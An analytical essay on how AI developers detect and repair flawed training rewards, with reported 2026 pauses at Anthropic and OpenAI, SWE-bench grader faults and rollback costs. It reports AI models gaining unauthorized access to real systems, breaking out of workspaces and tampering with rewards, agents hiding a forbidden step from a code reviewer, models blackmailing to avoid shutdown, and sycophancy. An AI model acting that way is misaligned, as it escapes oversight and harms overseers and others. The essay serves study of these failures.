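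By spring Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. In April it barred changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software and its review process. During that month it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking, and it returned each one to use only after repairing it. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide how it reaches its answers.

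The third interruption followed security incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed three of these on 30 July. It then paused the higher-risk training environments for its unreleased models for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported. During the pause it built a classifier, a program to detect attempts to break out of an environment. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed human review or a better classifier.

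A pause stops a faulty environment from affecting the model further, even before anyone knows how to fix it. But pausing is expensive, and someone has to recognise the fault first. Anthropic says its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

To estimate the harm such flaws can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted workspace, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the July incidents, but it hasn't established this and says cheating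 during training isn't the only cause. The company is reporting on its own conduct, though it plans to work with METR, which evaluates AI models, on an independent review of the incidents.

OpenAI also stopped work over the summer, and a significant number of its jobs were to stay paused until the company had moved them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. The 30-minute limit doesn't cover the time before a fault is detected.

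### Automating the repair

AI agents can now do part of the repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

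Chen and colleagues tried to rule out methods that raised the score without correcting the behaviour. Each problem had three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and a method scored zero overall unless it improved all of them. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers used another benchmark that the agents didn't know about to check whether the improvement carried over to new situations.

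The best-scoring method improved the result on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Each agent cost only about $4 an hour for the AI model, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of training.

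The agents sometimes cheated too. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 of the agents' work sessions and excluded the 2.4% in which they found cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. A developer that automates its repairs therefore also has to watch for reward hacking in the repair process.

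*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more serious concern about research that people can't easily check. Automated work could contain systematic errors that both the agents and their human supervisors miss, and developers would trust a system that was still flawed. This risk is smaller for the problems Chen and colleagues chose, because established benchmarks can measure whether a repair works.

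That choice also means somebody had identified each problem and built a way to measure it before the 48 hours began. In April 2025 OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so agents working from its scores would have had no reason to change the model.

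## The two kinds of correction compared stage by stage

AI developers' control over their own rewards suggests a short argument for optimism:

1. The developer holds the only working copy of the reward.
2. It can therefore change the reward whenever it likes.
3. A changed reward takes effect as soon as training resumes, so delivery and activation take almost no time.
4. A system can therefore exploit a flawed reward only briefly.

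### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

Several authors make parts of this argument, but none makes all of it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defend the first two steps in their essay "AI is easy to control". Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their claim that "we are the innate reward system" for AIs. They mean that developers shape an AI system's behaviour directly, as inborn drives do in people. Developers also control what the system sees, and they can reset it and rerun an experiment.

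Jan Leike, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, is the main source of optimism about repair. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that researchers had found "a real angle of attack on the problem that we can actually iterate on". In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that simple changes to training have since proved very effective at improving models' behaviour.

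Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is optimistic for a different reason. She suggests that the gap between what people value and what a system learns from examples may be small, and that more data should shrink it. If so, developers have less to correct and can take longer to correct it. But she doesn't discuss how quickly they could correct a flaw.

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, accepts that trial and error works in most technical fields, but argues that it fails when people can't see what went wrong. He gives the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but stop the software from reporting others, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same problems as before, or worse ones.

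Wentworth thinks training on human approval has the same effect, because it rewards a system for any fault that people overlook. He concludes that safety research should focus on cases where trial and error fails, since people will probably cope with the others. This advice about where to put effort is not an estimate of how common those cases are.

The first three steps of the optimistic argument are largely right about the reward itself. But the conclusion also assumes that the developer notices the flaw soon and that correcting the reward also corrects the system. Wentworth objects to the first of these assumptions.

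The argument also assumes that nothing obstructs the developer. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who expects people to keep improving their proxies "for a while" but fears that the systems optimising those proxies will eventually work against large attempts at repair. Researchers describe a system that accepts correction as corrigible. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) asks whether careful trial and error could make a somewhat corrigible system fully corrigible, and suggests that trying this with a superintelligence would probably fail.

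### The five stages side by side

When a reward is flawed, the developer has to correct both the reward, which it uses in training, and any model that has already learned from it, which millions of people may be using. The table compares both with software that customers install.

| Stage | Installed software | The flawed reward | A model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The vendor, an outside researcher or a victim finds the flaw, sometimes after months of attacks | The developer has to notice that high scores no longer mean good work | The developer's tests or users' complaints reveal bad behaviour |
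| Repair | The vendor writes and tests a patch, usually in days or weeks | An engineer edits the grader, or staff collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model | The developer trains the model further or returns to an earlier checkpoint |
| Release | The patch waits for the next scheduled update | Almost no wait | The corrected model waits for tests and often for the next version |
| Delivery | The owner or an automatic updater installs the patch | None, since the reward stays on the developer's computers | About a day for a hosted model; never, for some copies of a published one |
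| Activation | Someone restarts the program or device | The next training step uses the new reward | Users get the benefit once the new model runs, if training really removed the behaviour |

The reward does better than installed software at every stage after repair. The model is harder to compare. Its release stage can be slower than a software vendor's, as the dates of the Claude models that Leike discusses show. Anthropic released them on 22 May, 29 September and 24 November 2025, so the gaps were 130 and 56 days. If a finished correction had to wait for the next of these releases, the formula for irregular schedules gives an average wait of

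(130² + 56²) / 2(130 + 56) = 54 days

A patch that waits for Microsoft's monthly release takes about 15 days. AI developers have faster methods for some faults. For example, OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy in one night with a new system prompt, though a prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training.

### A fooled grader gives no alarm

An attack on installed software often leaves signs to investigate, such as a crash, encrypted files or strange traffic. But when a system fools a grader during training, the grader records a success and the average score rises, as everyone expects it to.

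SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, shows how long faults in a grader can last. Developers use it to measure systems, not to train them, but it checks answers much as a programming environment does. Each problem consists of a report of a real fault in a public Python project and the project's code. To solve it, the system must write a correction that passes all the tests, without seeing them.

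OpenAI created the benchmark because an earlier version had many unfair tests. Three expert engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 and published the result in August 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check, made 18 months later. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Even if all the problems that OpenAI didn't audit are sound, 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously faulty.

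In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct answer didn't need. One problem was to write a tool that reads Python's type hints, and its tests loaded a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentioned. A correct solution that used a different name would have failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't include. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

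These faults mostly made graders reject correct answers, so they are evidence of slow detection, not of systems fooling a grader. They may have been easier to find than faults that make a grader accept wrong answers. Wrong rejections hold scores down, and OpenAI began its audit because progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Wrong acceptances push scores up, which gives nobody a reason to look for them. The audit would also have missed most of them, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed, and a problem whose grader always accepted bad answers would have looked solved.

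One finding is closer to an example of a grader being fooled. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that its information about the setting came from the project's release notes, which were evidently in its training data. On a benchmark of 500 problems, 31 solutions add 6.2 percentage points to the score.

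OpenAI was suspicious of these successes because it already believed the problems were nearly unsolvable. A developer could plant such tasks in its training environments and treat any success as a warning. This would catch cheats that work on many tasks, but not one that depends on a mistake in a single grader.

Training environments have comparable faults, which Anthropic found when it reviewed its own in April 2026. Evaluating work may well be easier than producing it for many tasks, as Leike told 80,000 Hours, but it can still be slow. Checking SWE-bench Verified took thousands of reviews and still left dozens of faults.

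### How a cheat spreads before anyone sees it

Even a short delay in detection can matter a great deal, because training makes a successful cheat more common.

Suppose that staff read 200 of a system's attempts each day and recognise half the cheats they read. At first, 1 attempt in 10,000 is a cheat, and the number doubles every day because cheats score well. Staff can expect to catch their first cheat after about a week, when roughly 1% of attempts are cheats. If they read only 20 attempts a day, they can expect to catch one after ten days, when cheats make up about 10% of attempts. Reading a tenth as many attempts delays detection by just over three days, but cheats are ten times as common when staff find the first one.

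These numbers are invented. Automatic monitors can read far more than 20 or 200 attempts, but reading more doesn't help catch a cheat that neither the staff nor the monitor can recognise.

### Can users raise the alarm?

Cursor's engineers give the usual reply that live users report failures quickly. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days of the update. Hosted models have an advantage here over much installed software because the developer can see how people use the model, and a fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 may come up many times a day.

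However, users can report only what they notice and dislike. A programmer will complain if a program won't run, but may be satisfied for months with one that contains a rare error. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. Complaints also become less informative if the developer trains on them. The number of complaints falls when the model improves, but also when its remaining faults are harder to spot, and the developer can't tell from the number alone which has happened.

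Some harms also appear too late for quick reports to catch. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A short laboratory trial couldn't have revealed the damage to people's health, because it took decades of widespread use to become clear. If an assistant slowly made its users worse at checking facts for themselves, weekly revisions of its reward wouldn't help until somebody had measured the decline.

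User reports also come after release. By then, most models have finished learning from the flawed reward, so the reports can't shorten the time a flaw spends in training. Cursor is an exception because it trains on live use.

### What remains after the reward is fixed

A patched program stops running the old code once it restarts, but correcting a flawed grader does not change the weights of a model already trained with it. The developer has to train the behaviour out of the model or go back to a version that never learned it.

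Further training works poorly if the behaviour has become almost universal. In one common method, the system tries the same task several times, and training strengthens whatever the better attempts have in common. If it makes eight attempts and all of them are cheats, the corrected grader gives them all zero, and training has no better attempt to strengthen. The table shows how often at least one of the eight is honest.

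| Share of attempts that are cheats | Chance that at least one attempt in eight is honest |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

When 99.9% of attempts are cheats, fewer than one group in a hundred contains an honest attempt, and that attempt must also succeed before the corrected reward can reinforce it. Fixing the reward when half the attempts are cheats is therefore much easier than fixing it a few days later. The developer can avoid this problem by training the system directly on examples of honest work, without waiting for it to produce any.

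Wolf and colleagues saw a related difficulty when they kept training the latest version of their model against new reward models. Anthropic's experiment with faulty environments also raises the concern that a system may learn more than the cheat itself. A developer that checked only for the cheat could then miss part of what it needed to correct.

Leike's evidence is more encouraging. Several models from early 2025 would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with new training examples, new tasks and artificial data for its reward models. According to Leike, this kind of misbehaviour fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and stayed there. While working on Opus 4.5, the company also found a dataset that made the model more likely to recognise tests. After Anthropic removed the dataset, the finished model recognised tests much less often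 and misbehaved much less.

These results show that developers can greatly reduce a known bad behaviour from one model to the next, but not that training removes a behaviour nobody is measuring. Anthropic's main measure is automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another and a third judges the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, though he thinks this explains only a small part of the progress. He expects the work to become harder once people can no longer understand what their models are doing.

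Belrose and Pope expect training to remove even a hidden intention. In their view, a secret plan to harm people would take up parts of the network that training could put to better use, so training would gradually dismantle the plan. Byrnes objects that a person can have a secret desire for years without their brain overwriting it. His objection is mainly about future systems that learn differently from today's language models, and he finds much of the optimism plausible for systems like today's.

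Byrnes raises a further problem with systems that keep learning while they work. An experiment shows only how such a system behaved that day, and even reading the morning's news might change it. Developers could test how the system learns in many settings, but they would still face thousands of copies that had each learned something different. A correction that worked on one copy might not work on another.

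### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

During training, developers can avoid the problem of unlearning by returning to a checkpoint from before the flaw had any effect. The model hasn't yet done anything for customers, so going back can remove the flaw's whole effect on it. A software vendor can't do quite the same for its customers, because reinstalling last month's program doesn't recover data that an intruder stole in the meantime.

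The price is the training since that checkpoint. If a flaw affects training for D days before anyone notices and takes R days to repair, the developer also has to spend about D days repeating the lost work. The delay to the finished model is

R + D

and the model is back where it was 2D + R days after the flaw began to affect it. Detection therefore counts twice. Anthropic lost three days of training when it rolled Mythos Preview back, which is cheap. With a flaw that had gone unnoticed for two months, a developer would have to discard two months of work.

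That cost gives the developer a strong reason to keep the affected model and try to train the behaviour away. The developer may also not know which checkpoint is clean. A cheat that appeared in 1 of 10,000 attempts when reviewers first looked could have begun weeks earlier, and going back to the wrong checkpoint would preserve a weaker form of the habit.

Returning to an earlier version is easier once a model is in use, as when OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o. Users lose some improvements for a while, but the developer can protect them from the new fault without repeating any training. The older version may have a milder form of the same fault, though, if the flawed reward was also used to train it.

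### Models the developer can't replace

Delivery takes almost no time for the reward and usually for a hosted model, but not for a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone may have downloaded a copy, and the developer can offer a corrected version but can't make people use it. The old copies are like the cameras that can't be updated, except that they can last longer because a file doesn't wear out.

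Many people also build on published models. A company might train a copy to answer questions about insurance, and a second company might sell that version inside its own product. If the original developer corrects the model, the first company has to repeat its training and tests on the new version before the second can start updating its product. The same chain of delays slows fixes for Android phones. An insurance company may not know that the correction matters to its product.

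Published copies have one advantage over vulnerable software because they stop learning from the flawed reward at publication, so the fault doesn't grow unless somebody trains them again. Many users will also move to newer models because these are more capable. The people least likely to move are those whose old model works well enough and those who want the behaviour that the developer has corrected.

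Ease of revision also carries risks. Leike says that making a malicious version of Claude would be "pretty easy" with the methods that improved its behaviour. Claude's weights are private, so Anthropic decides who may revise it. If a model's weights are published, anyone with a copy can revise it, including to undo the developer's corrections.

Hosted models have a smaller version of the delivery problem. Many developers let business customers stay on a particular dated version of a model, so that a product they have tested keeps working the same way. These customers have much the same reason to wait as an industrial plant that runs only approved software. The new version may correct a flaw, but it may also change the format of its answers or handle some requests worse.

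Suppose 80% of a model's use moves to the corrected version after one day and the other 20% stays on the old one until the developer retires it 180 days later. The average delay is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 180 = 36.8 days

Nearly all of the delay comes from the fifth that stayed on the old version. Unlike the maker of an old camera, the developer can shorten this delay whenever it chooses, because the old version runs on the developer's own servers. It could retire a dangerous version the same day, though some customers' products would break. How soon it does so depends on what it has promised its customers and how many of them it is willing to upset.

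### What it costs to stop

A developer that can correct a reward at any time may still not do so promptly. A plant operator can often justify leaving a flaw in place until the next planned stop, and an AI developer may reason the same way about a training run. Stopping a training run is easier in some respects, because the developer can save a checkpoint and resume from it later, whereas a plant's furnace cools down during a stop. The developer can also switch off one suspicious environment and keep the others running, much as a plant might repair one machine while the rest continue to work.

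A full pause mainly leaves computers idle and delays the release. Suppose an automatic check reports a possible flaw, staff need three days to investigate, and such reports are right 10% of the time. If the developer pauses, it loses three days of computing whether or not the report is right. If it continues, it has to discard those three days of computing only if the report is right, so it loses 0.3 days on average.

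Judged by computing alone, then, the developer should keep training. Pausing makes sense only if continuing could do harm that a return to an earlier checkpoint wouldn't undo, such as an attack on another company's systems. Call that harm h, measured in days of computing. Pausing is better when

0.1 × h > 3 − 0.3

so h has to exceed 27 days of computing. If the developer can put the idle computers to other work and lose only a fifth of their value, a pause costs 0.6 days instead of three and the threshold falls to three days. Developers can therefore make safety pauses much cheaper by having other work ready, just as a plant with a spare server can patch without stopping.

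False alarms also raise the threshold for pausing. If reports were right half the time, pausing and leaving the computers fully idle would be worthwhile once h exceeded three days instead of 27. A better check would have given Anthropic's reviewers more reason to act on the correct warnings they dismissed.

The calculation leaves out competition. A developer that pauses for a month may release its model after a rival does. The developer bears that loss, while users and outsiders may bear much of the harm from a flawed reward. Plant operators face a similar mismatch when an attack would harm people nearby, but it could also damage their own equipment, so they have a direct reason to prevent it.

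Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted the disruption of pausing in the summer of 2026, but by then AI systems had gained access to real computers without permission and the harm was visible. A reward that slightly favours flattery or careless code is a more ordinary flaw, and it gives a developer much less reason to stop at once. Each time somebody proposes a repair, waiting until the end of the training run may look sensible.
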